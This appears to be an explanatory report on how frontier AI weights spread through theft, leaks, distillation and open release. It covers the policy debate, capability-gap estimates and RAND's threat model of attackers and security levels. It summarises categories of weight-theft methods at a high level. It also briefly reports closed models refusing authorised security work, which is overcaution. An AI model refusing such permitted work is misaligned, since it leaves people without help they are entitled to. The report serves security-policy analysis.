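# Weight theft and deliberate release as routes by which advanced AI models spread

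## How a model's capabilities reach other hands

An advanced AI model's abilities can spread beyond the company that built it if the company publishes the model, an intruder or employee steals it, or a rival builds something close to it. These possibilities matter to a dispute over whether developers should let anyone download frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Some people argue that such models will leak or be stolen anyway, so publishing them adds little risk. Others reply that even imperfect security makes theft expensive and limits stolen models to a few capable states, whereas publication makes a model available to everyone at once.

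The dispute intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model nearly as capable as the best American ones, and then released its weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the launch prompted an open letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models.

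### What the weights are

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what the function does, and training is the long and expensive process of adjusting them until the outputs are useful. A computer stores the weights like any other data, usually split into many files for convenience. Copying them loses nothing and leaves the original in place. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without having paid to train it. They can also modify it, for instance by training it a little further (fine-tuning) so that it stops refusing harmful requests. A model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging published weights is called a derivative model.

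The size of the file is the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. Kimi K3 makes a convenient example because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card that accompanies the weights, gives both figures: 2.8 trillion parameters, in a format that uses 4 bits for each. Eight bits make a byte, so each parameter takes half a byte:

2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or about 1.4 terabytes

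The real file is about 6 per cent larger because the format also stores a shared scale factor for every 32 weights. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for training, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes. Either version fits on a hard drive from an ordinary computer shop.

Kimi K3 sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to 16 of its 896 "experts", or sub-networks, so it uses only 104 billion of its parameters per token. This saves computation but does not shrink the model file. Different tokens go to different experts, so anyone running the model needs all of them and data-centre hardware to hold them.

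### The routes

Most people use frontier models through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. The customer gets answers, but the weights stay on the servers. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that this arrangement lets the developer update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor how people use the model, or shut it down.

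In an open-weight release, the developer deliberately publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. A licence may set conditions on use, as Kimi K3's does, but the developer cannot see what people do with their copies or recall them. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that add the training data and code to the weights, so that others can replicate the work. Such releases are rare near the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

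Weight theft is the taking of closed weights without permission, by intruders or insiders. The thief may keep the file or post it online. A public leak occurs when closed weights or code become downloadable by anyone without the developer's consent, whether through theft or by mistake. A private theft may give the model to one intelligence service, while a public leak makes it available to the same people as an open-weight release would.

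Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it doesn't require a copy of the original model's files. It is usually done through paid access and against the provider's terms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The last route is independent rebuilding, in which another developer reaches a similar level with its own data, methods and computing power. The same company may do original research and also distil a rival's model, and outsiders have trouble telling how much each contributed.

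| Route | What the recipient gets | Who gets it | How soon | Does the developer know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed access through an interface | Answers only | Customers the developer accepts | At launch | Yes, and it can monitor use and cut it off |
| Open-weight release | Exact weights | Anyone | When the developer chooses | Yes, but it cannot monitor later use |
| Public leak | Exact weights | Anyone | Any time after training, even before launch | Usually, once the copy circulates |
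| Private theft | Exact weights | The thief and the thief's chosen partners | Any time after training, even before launch | Possibly never |
| Distillation | An imitation | The copier, or anyone if the copier publishes | After access opens, plus time to collect outputs and train | Sometimes, from usage records |
| Independent rebuilding | A different model of similar ability | The rival, or anyone if the rival publishes | Typically months later | Yes, if the rival launches its model |

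Kimi K3 has been in two of these rows. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. On that day only the interface was available. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported a plan to publish the weights on 27 July, and a countdown on the download page, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed the same date. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and models, records that the weights were released on 27 July. Kimi K3 was therefore a closed model for eleven days, and accounts that date the open-weight release to 16 July confuse it with the launch.

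### Weights and algorithmic secrets

The weights file contains the result of training but not the algorithmic secrets used to produce it. These secrets are the know-how for building a model, such as how to prepare the data, which designs make training cheaper, and what to do when a run goes wrong. Someone who takes only the weights can work out much of the model's design from how the numbers are arranged, but will not find the training data or the failed experiments from which the developer learned what works.

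In a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls that early critics of OpenAI's plan to be open, Alexander among them, expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak. Anyone with an open model could then have become a frontier lab. Instead, Alexander writes, people can use such a model "but not improve upon it". That is a little too strong, since fine-tuning improves a model at particular tasks, but producing the next generation takes computing power and know-how that the model file does not supply.

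A model's weights and the knowledge of how it was designed can also spread together. Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 describes the architecture in some detail, including the number of layers and the new attention mechanisms, and states that the design made training about 2.5 times more efficient than its predecessor's. A rival could learn from that description without downloading the weights. A spy inside a laboratory might likewise take documents without taking the weights. Limits on how much data can leave the building would do little to stop this, because documents are small.

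### Marginal risk

The dispute is over how much risk a release adds beyond what would exist without it, which researchers call marginal risk. The baseline for this comparison is a world without the release, which nobody observes. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline of this kind, which is often hard to establish.

An example from the same work shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. It scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model, which looks alarming if such knowledge would otherwise be available only through a company's interface. The release added much less relative to open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which already performed comparably on the test, though OpenAI still concluded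 that the release could add new biological capabilities. This second baseline also has a problem, because if every developer compares its model only with the last one published, a series of small steps can add up to a large one that nobody assessed.

For the argument about theft, the counterfactual has to include the chance that the weights get out in some other way. Suppose the developer keeps them closed. Let *q* be the probability that they leak to the public anyway, and *s* the probability that a thief takes them and keeps them private. Write *P* for the expected harm if the weights are public, *T* for the harm if only the thief has them, and *C* for the harm if they stay secure, including any harm from other models. Ignoring timing, the marginal risk of publishing is

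*P* − [*qP* + *sT* + (1 − *q* − *s*)*C*]

which rearranges to

(1 − *q* − *s*)(*P* − *C*) + *s*(*P* − *T*)

The first term covers the case in which security would have held. The second covers the case in which a thief would have had the weights but the public would not. If a public leak is nearly certain, *q* is close to 1 and both terms almost vanish, so publishing adds little harm. A near-certain private theft removes only the first term, and the second is small only if one thief would do about as much harm as everybody together.

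As an illustration with invented numbers, let *P* be 100, *T* 60 and *C* 20, with a 10 per cent chance of a public leak and a 50 per cent chance of a private theft. The marginal risk is then 0.4 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 52, compared with 80 if the weights were perfectly secure. The 60 per cent chance of losing the weights therefore reduces the marginal risk by about a third. The formula leaves out the benefits of release, except that defensive uses of a public model would lower *P*. It also treats a leak next week the same as a leak in two years, which is a serious simplification for a fast-moving technology.

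### How far open models trail closed ones

Even if nobody steals a model's weights, other developers catch up, and some of them publish their own weights. The capability gap is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It is directly relevant to *C* because a shorter gap means the public gets a comparable model sooner, whatever a given developer decides.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It combined many benchmarks into a single index, took each day's best open-weight model, and looked for the latest date at which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test favours the open models, which count as level if they beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings. Requiring a strictly higher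 score lengthens the gap to six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The most recent overall figure comes from the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), whose *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* uses a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He found on 3 December that the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, up from 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so a measurement taken just after a release makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they usually are. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

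Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights appeared on 27 July. Ninety-five days earlier was 23 April, the date Epoch lists for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Raschka had used Kimi K3's launch date, 16 July, the lag would have been 84 days.

Government testers have reported longer gaps. In April 2026 tests, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI judged the overall capabilities of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, to be similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months. Three to eight months is a fair range for 2026, with the newest measurement at the short end. Scott Alexander's figure of about six months falls within that range, but it is only a commentator's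 estimate.

A single number also leaves out differences between tasks. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the abilities of current systems "jagged", and Kimi K3 fits the description. By Moonshot's own figures, it scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of graduate-level science questions (93.5 to 92.6) but well below it on a test of operating a computer (58.3 to 66.1).

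Its offensive cyber skills lagged further. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI gave it 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap for open-weight models in general at six to seven months as of October 2026. UK AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from the six to ten it measured for earlier models.

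Most of these figures probably understate how far closed models are ahead of open-weight ones. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their most capable models, which an index built on public scores cannot include. This matters particularly for theft, because an intruder can take a model before its developer launches it, and that model may be further ahead of the best public download than any of these figures indicate.

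## The argument that weights will get out anyway, and the replies

The best-known argument that closing models is futile is *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 essay by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. He wrote that closing American models to keep them from China, as some people want, "will not work" and would only disadvantage the United States and its allies. He argued that America's adversaries are skilled spies, that a model small enough for a thumb drive is "relatively easy" to steal, and that few technology companies do much to make theft harder. He expected that if models were closed, a handful of big companies and America's geopolitical rivals would have the best ones, while startups, universities and small businesses would miss out.

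It is only a slight exaggeration to say that model weights fit on a thumb drive, even for a model as large as Kimi K3, but a file's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to access.

The passage addresses only a worry about China. A state with a large intelligence service may well be able to steal a closed model, but a criminal gang or a terrorist group would not necessarily end up with the same file. The passage therefore cannot show on its own that publication adds little risk. Zuckerberg argued separately that large institutions can counter smaller bad actors because they have more computing power and can do more with the same models.

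Pablo Chavez, a former policy executive at Google Cloud, compared Zuckerberg's essay with one that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the same month. Altman thought the United States and its allies could still protect their AI infrastructure from Chinese intruders. Chavez read Zuckerberg as assuming that the intruders were already inside and that the solution was to keep moving faster than they could. Each position suited its author's business. OpenAI sold access to its models, so it had to protect them. Meta mainly used AI in its own products and did not want to depend on a supplier that might grow strong enough to threaten its advertising.

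### What Zuckerberg kept and dropped in 2026

Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 Zuckerberg was stressing the risks of very capable AI. Over the following year, Meta mixed open and closed releases. He returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words that contains nothing about espionage or stolen weights.

Zuckerberg still fears that a few companies will control the technology, and still expects defenders to outmatch attackers because they have more computing power. But his main argument is now about the balance of power. He writes that one person with a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, all systems would become more secure. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people raise.

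He does not apply this reasoning to theft, but it could make the prospect of a private theft a reason to publish. In the formula for marginal risk, *P* is the harm if the weights are public and *T* is the harm if only the thief has them. If sole possession is the greater danger, *T* is larger than *P*, and publication would reduce the harm by breaking the thief's monopoly. But a thief never has a monopoly, because the developer keeps its own copy and can give defenders access through an interface. The comparison is therefore between two rivals having the weights and everybody having them.

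Another passage is in tension with the 2024 argument. Zuckerberg now writes that rivals copy innovations within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He also credits export controls on chips with slowing foreign laboratories. If two months matter that much, security that delays a theft by two months is valuable even if the theft eventually succeeds. The essay also proposes that laboratories give the government copies of partly trained models so that officials can prepare for new capabilities. That would put valuable weights in more places, and Zuckerberg does not discuss how anyone would guard them.

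Meta itself acts as though keeping weights closed has some use. In the essay, it promises to release "some" open models and gives its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes the first of them, Muse Glimmer, as a family small enough to run on a laptop, with the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 to follow. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals', and to gain a political argument for government support. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, points out that the essay never mentions advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter and pays for the computing power. With that income, Meta can afford to give models away more easily than a company that depends on model subscriptions.

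### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, followed the launch of Kimi K3. Park, in *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn't Show*, counted 25 companies as signatories when the letter launched, without OpenAI or Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft's page listed more than 270 a day later. The August list includes Google and OpenAI but still not Anthropic.

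The signatories make a much weaker claim about theft than Zuckerberg did in 2024. They write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", which is true of nearly any computer system, and the statement gives no indication of how often this happens. They treat breaches as one reason not to rely on a small number of closed providers, each of which would be a single point of failure. That supports having several models available, including some open ones, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should publish its most capable model. The signatories also concede the main opposing point, that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

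Many of the letter's signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run their own copies, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and dozens of the startups that signed build products on models that others paid to train. OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, risked little by signing, because the signatories asked the government to hold back from restrictions and did not commit to publishing anything themselves.

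Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He denied ever having sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. He argues that it doesn't matter whether anyone publishes those models, since the most dangerous one might go secretly to the Chinese army. His second fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models whose goals go wrong. He thinks open weights may be riskier in these cases because they are hard to monitor, it is hard to keep safeguards on them, and a developer cannot withdraw them.

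He asks for controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He proposes the tests in response to the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. He says it may help them in some fields, but in biology a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. He would rather measure these effects before a release than assume what they will be.

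Amodei doesn't answer the point about breaches. None of his three measures concerns the security of laboratories' own weights, and he mentions the theft of AI only by quoting Vice President Vance. Yet a stolen American model would be as useful to an authoritarian government as one it built itself, so his greater fear, that such governments will have powerful AI, is also a reason to guard weights closely. Part of an answer is that a developer can publish a closed model later but can't take back one it has published. Theft is just as irreversible, but it might not happen, whereas deliberate publication makes the loss of control certain.

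Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics accused it of using safety to hold back competitors whose models are free. Amodei replies that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He also says that weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, should be exempt from testing. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls that exemption the right structure. It adds that a rich laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team, and that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone.

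### One premise, opposite conclusions

In January 2024, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used the weakness of laboratory security to defend open source. He said in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* that software companies are easy to penetrate, for instance by hiring cleaners to put a USB stick into a machine at night. He argued that hiding the code therefore only hides its flaws until a thief finds them, while publishing it lets many people find and fix them.

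Publishing the code of ordinary software can make it safer because more readers can find mistakes, which a new version then corrects. But a model that can help design a weapon may be working as trained. Having more people examine it will not remove that ability, and an attacker can keep using an old copy after the developer releases a safer one. The comparison with software fits better for flaws in a model's behaviour, such as hidden biases, which outside researchers can look for more thoroughly when they have the weights.

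In his more famous remarks, from March 2024, Andreessen was reasoning from a hypothetical, though readers often take them for a recommendation. Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, reports that Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, asked Andreessen whether he would "open source the Manhattan Project". Andreessen took up the comparison "for discussion". If AI was like atomic technology in 1943, and the danger was China getting hold of it, then AI laboratories would need armed guards, security clearances and constant surveillance. He wrote that they had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and he assumed that China was downloading their research and code every night. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, quotes his conclusion that "OpenAI must be immediately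 nationalized".

His next post began, "Of course every part of this is absurd." He said that AI is mathematics and nothing like a nuclear weapon, and that the government should not nationalise AI companies. He was arguing that the comparison with the bomb must be absurd because it leads to nationalisation, which is absurd. The claim about nightly downloads is part of the thought experiment, so it is harder to tell how seriously he meant it, but his remarks in January suggest that he did think theft was easy. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups and later signed the industry letter.

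Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quoted the Swiss cheese passage a few months later in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He left out the follow-up post and drew the conclusion that Andreessen had mocked. Aschenbrenner expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, within a few years, and thought it would decide the balance of military power. On that view an unguarded model file is a national emergency, because an adversary who steals it gets the benefit of trillions of dollars of investment in one operation. He wrote that the worst case would be the theft of a model able to do AI research by itself, since the thief could use it to build even better models and erase America's lead.

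He was as gloomy as Zuckerberg about security. He wrote that laboratories could barely defend themselves against amateurs. One expert had told him that if China made stealing the weights of an AGI its top priority, it would probably succeed even if private companies ran a crash security programme. Cutting the chance of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project, with isolated data centres and closely vetted staff. But he thought this "shouldn't lead to fatalism". China had not yet made AI its top target, so laboratories only had to improve their security faster than the spying intensified, starting with ordinary measures that some trading firms already use to protect their secrets.

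Aschenbrenner replied to the complaint that security slows research by arguing that a country that does research at 90 per cent speed and keeps the results is better off than one that loses everything it discovers. He also thought that a country with a lead of one or two years could pause to make its systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would force it to race. One objection from the safety side is that better security might make countries race harder, because a lead that nobody can steal is more valuable.

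Aschenbrenner's most urgent worry was algorithmic secrets rather than weights, and he predicted that American laboratories would leak the key ones to China within 12 to 24 months. When that period ended in mid-2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the American frontier, whereas he had expected a gap of years if the secrets stayed safe. Leaks could explain the smaller gap, but so could distillation or good independent research. Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund that bets on rapid progress in AI, so he has a financial interest in persuading people that AI is important.

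Zuckerberg and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether weak security is fixed or a choice. Zuckerberg took it as given that technology companies are careless, although he runs one of the largest and could change how it guards its models. A company that plans to publish its weights also has less reason to pay to protect them, so expecting weak security can help cause it.

### Taking the claim apart

"The weights will get out anyway" bundles several claims together, and different versions of the argument need different ones.

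| Version | Theft is likely | It happens early | The thief is the actor we fear | Others get the weights too | Closure has real costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing models will not keep them from China, so publish | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| The weights will leak, so publishing adds little risk from anyone | Needed, unless they leak by accident | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Only to recommend release |
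| Closed models can fail, so keep open ones available | It need only be possible | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Theft would be a disaster, so lock the laboratories down | Needed, at present levels of security | Needed | Needed | Not needed, but adds to the case | They must be bearable |

The likelihood of theft depends on the attacker and on how much the developer spends to stop it. Speakers easily move from saying that most companies could not keep out a determined state to saying that most could not keep out anybody, which is a much stronger claim. Keeping weights closed would be useless against criminals only if the stronger claim were true.

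A theft matters if it gives the thief something that isn't yet free to download. Open-weight models are three to eight months behind closed ones, so stealing a model two years after its launch gains the thief little, but stealing it before launch may give the thief a lead over everyone except its developer. Mishcon de Reya argues that closed weights "may buy time" without changing the long-term outcome, but time is most of what defenders of closed weights want. Software companies can use a few months to repair flaws before attackers have a model that finds them. The same few months would help much less in biology, where defences take years by Amodei's own estimate, and delay does little good in any field if nobody uses it to prepare.

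Someone who worries mainly about the Chinese military can reasonably conclude that a successful Chinese theft has already done the damage. That conclusion doesn't follow for someone who worries about a lone attacker with a grudge and some laboratory training, because such an attacker has no spies to steal a model. Mishcon de Reya argues that restriction makes things harder for "the lower tiers of attacker" but does little against those who can train their own model or steal one. The firm presents this as a weakness of closed weights, but hindering the lower tiers is also their purpose if those tiers include people willing to cause mass harm.

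**Wider access.** The argument is weakest where it moves from "a rival state has it" to "everyone may have it". A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep quiet. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, notes that public knowledge of the theft would harm the thief diplomatically. If the thief published the model or sold access to it, the developer could easily recognise it, for instance by entering a secret phrase that it had trained the model to respond to. Laboratories might then tighten their security and prevent the next theft. Publishing the model would also give it to the thief's own rivals.

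The step is sounder for other kinds of thief. An insider who believes that AI should be free might post the weights online, and a criminal might sell them to anyone who pays. A second intruder could steal them from the first, whose security may be worse than the original developer's. A state could also give the model to a domestic company, which could train its own model on unlimited outputs from the stolen one and publish the new model's weights. The public would then have an imitation of the stolen model, and the theft would be harder to detect than if the original weights had been published. This last possibility deserves more attention than it gets, since several of the leading Chinese developers publish their weights.

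Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, reports a slogan that supporters of open weights have adapted from the gun debate: "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The slogan doesn't distinguish between kinds of outlaw. A foreign intelligence service might have the model anyway, but a lone blackmailer would probably have to wait for somebody to publish it.

Keeping models closed has real costs. The letter lists many, including higher prices, dependence on one supplier, and less control over private data. Mishcon de Reya adds that closed models often refuse legitimate security work, even when the client has authorised it in writing, and that lawyers and researchers sometimes need to keep material on their own machines. But most of these costs arise from having no good open models at all. The letter's signatories advise businesses to reserve frontier models for "genuine frontier problems"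 and use smaller, specialised ones everywhere else. If they are right, most of the economic benefit comes from models well below the frontier, and holding back the few most capable ones for a time would sacrifice much less of it. The hardest exception is defence against cyberattacks, because defenders may need a model as good as the attacker's.

### Each case at its best

The case for release is stronger if it doesn't depend on theft being certain. Its defenders can say that the most dangerous states will get strong models anyway, by stealing them, distilling them or training their own, and that somebody will probably publish a comparable model for everyone else within months. Keeping one company's weights closed therefore delays weaker attackers only briefly, while it deprives honest users of the weights, including people who defend hospitals and small companies from hackers. The effects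 of a restriction may also be hard to undo, since developers and customers who move to foreign models may not come back. The argument is strong for a model that is only slightly better than the best freely downloadable one and adds little to what an attacker can already do.

The case for withholding weights holds even if security is imperfect, as long as it delays some thieves and stops many others, including people who would do serious harm. A state that stole a dangerous model would still risk a pandemic in its own cities and retaliation from its enemies, whereas some of the people who would download a published copy face neither deterrent. The case is strongest for a model well ahead of anything public, in a field where attack is easier than defence. It also commits its supporters to good security, because a developer that cites the danger of release but guards its weights poorly gives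 up the benefits of openness for little safety.

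## Threat models of what it takes to steal weights

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what resources they have and how they might get in. Much of the later work on the theft of AI weights builds on the threat model in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. The report sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each intended to stop the class with the same number. People can use this scheme to specify which attackers could take the weights from a laboratory with given protections, which is more precise than saying "the weights will get out anyway".

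### Five attackers and five levels

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most such efforts |
| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely to stop syndicates and insiders |
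| OC4: standard state operations | 100 people from various professions, with a state's backing | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely to stop most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations |

The budgets cover only the operation itself. A state has usually already paid for its hacking tools and its means of intercepting communications, so one more attack costs it much less than it would cost an outsider starting from nothing.

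The top two classes, OC4 and OC5, differ partly in how much a government cares about the target. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few operations they most want to succeed. Insiders and criminal syndicates share a class because defending against either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ.

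### How experts rated the ways in

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. RAND included a method if it found evidence of the method's use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to nonpublic uses.

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. RAND then showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate the scores in person.

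The final scores run from 1, meaning the attacker has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, to 5, meaning a chance above 80 per cent. The table below counts the methods that scored 4 or 5, a chance above 60 per cent. No method scored that high for amateurs.

| Category of method | Methods listed | Above 60% for OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
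| Compromising passwords and other credentials | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Methods specific to AI | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Physical access | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
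| **Total** | **38** | **2** | **13** | **18** | **29** |

A criminal syndicate or an insider has eleven more of these promising methods than a lone professional, and a top-priority state operation has eleven more than a routine one. Six of the eleven that a top-priority operation adds involve people or premises, so a company can't deal with them by buying better software. RAND counts eight methods in its text that only states could feasibly use, but lists nine in its table. The least likely of the nine is a military takeover.

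The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protections, which may be easier to break into than a frontier laboratory. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The scores therefore don't give the chance that a particular laboratory will lose its weights within a year, even if they are multiplied or added together.

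Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. The experts agreed more about attackers up to OC3 than about states, and the claim that theft is inevitable is mostly about states. RAND had no set of failed and successful attempts at weight theft to check the experts' judgement against. It relied on examples of attacks on other targets, such as intelligence agencies, phone users and software companies.

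A list of detected attacks would not have settled the matter either, because the public record probably understates the threat by an amount outsiders cannot check. An earlier RAND study of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker, found that a median of five years passed between an attacker's discovery of a flaw and its detection by someone else. Many of the national-security experts also said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

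Expert judgement can't establish how many operations target weights each year, or what share of them would succeed against an SL3 laboratory. The claim that SL4 measures stop OC4 attackers also comes from consulting experts, not from testing.

The scores are also two years old. RAND marked social engineering (tricking staff), password cracking and all five AI-specific methods as liable to change very quickly. With help from a downloadable model such as Kimi K3, a lone attacker in 2026 may be able to do some things that required a team in 2024.

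### Who could still get in

Security is useful even if no laboratory can keep out the most capable attackers, because each security level also stops weaker ones. People who call theft inevitable usually have OC5 in mind, or at least a capable state, and they may be right about such attackers.

A laboratory at SL2 follows ordinary good security practice throughout the company. This will probably stop hobbyists and most lone professionals, but three of the five classes of attacker remain a threat, including criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees and the intelligence services of many countries. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at this level, because SL2 has no measures designed to stop them. Some of these thieves would sell the weights or post them online, so a public leak is a serious possibility.

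At SL3, the two remaining classes are mainly intelligence agencies and state-sponsored hacking groups. At SL4, only OC5 remains, so a capable government would have to make the laboratory one of its few top priorities to steal the weights. Publishing the weights gives them to all five classes, including amateurs whom SL1 would probably have stopped.

Moving from SL2 to SL3 therefore stops many of the thieves most likely to spread the weights. In the formula for marginal risk, it should reduce *q*, the chance of a public leak, by a larger proportion than *s*, the chance of a private theft, because states have good reasons to keep a stolen model to themselves. Moving from SL3 to SL4 mainly reduces *s*. Anyone who argues that publication adds little risk because the weights will leak to everybody assumes that the laboratory stays below SL3 or that a state thief would pass the model on. The next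 section covers whether laboratories have reached SL3.

Counting classes in this way does flatter the defender somewhat. A level describes how a system fares against a typical operation, but a thief needs to succeed only once. Suppose an SL4 laboratory stops 95 per cent of OC4 operations, and 20 of them target it over several years. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

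1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

If the laboratory stops 99 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 18 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed one may alert the defenders or teach the attackers something. But the calculation shows why security that is "likely to stop most operations" may still fail when several states keep trying.

Better security makes theft more expensive, but the expense alone may not deter a state. Individual zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, which is little money for a large intelligence service. A state has more reason to worry that using a zero-day may reveal it, when it could have been used for other operations. An OC5 operation also occupies a thousand skilled people who could have been working on something else. Better security may therefore lead a government to choose another target even if it could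 easily afford the attack.

### The main defences and what they cost

The experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones contribute most to security. They argued most about the measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

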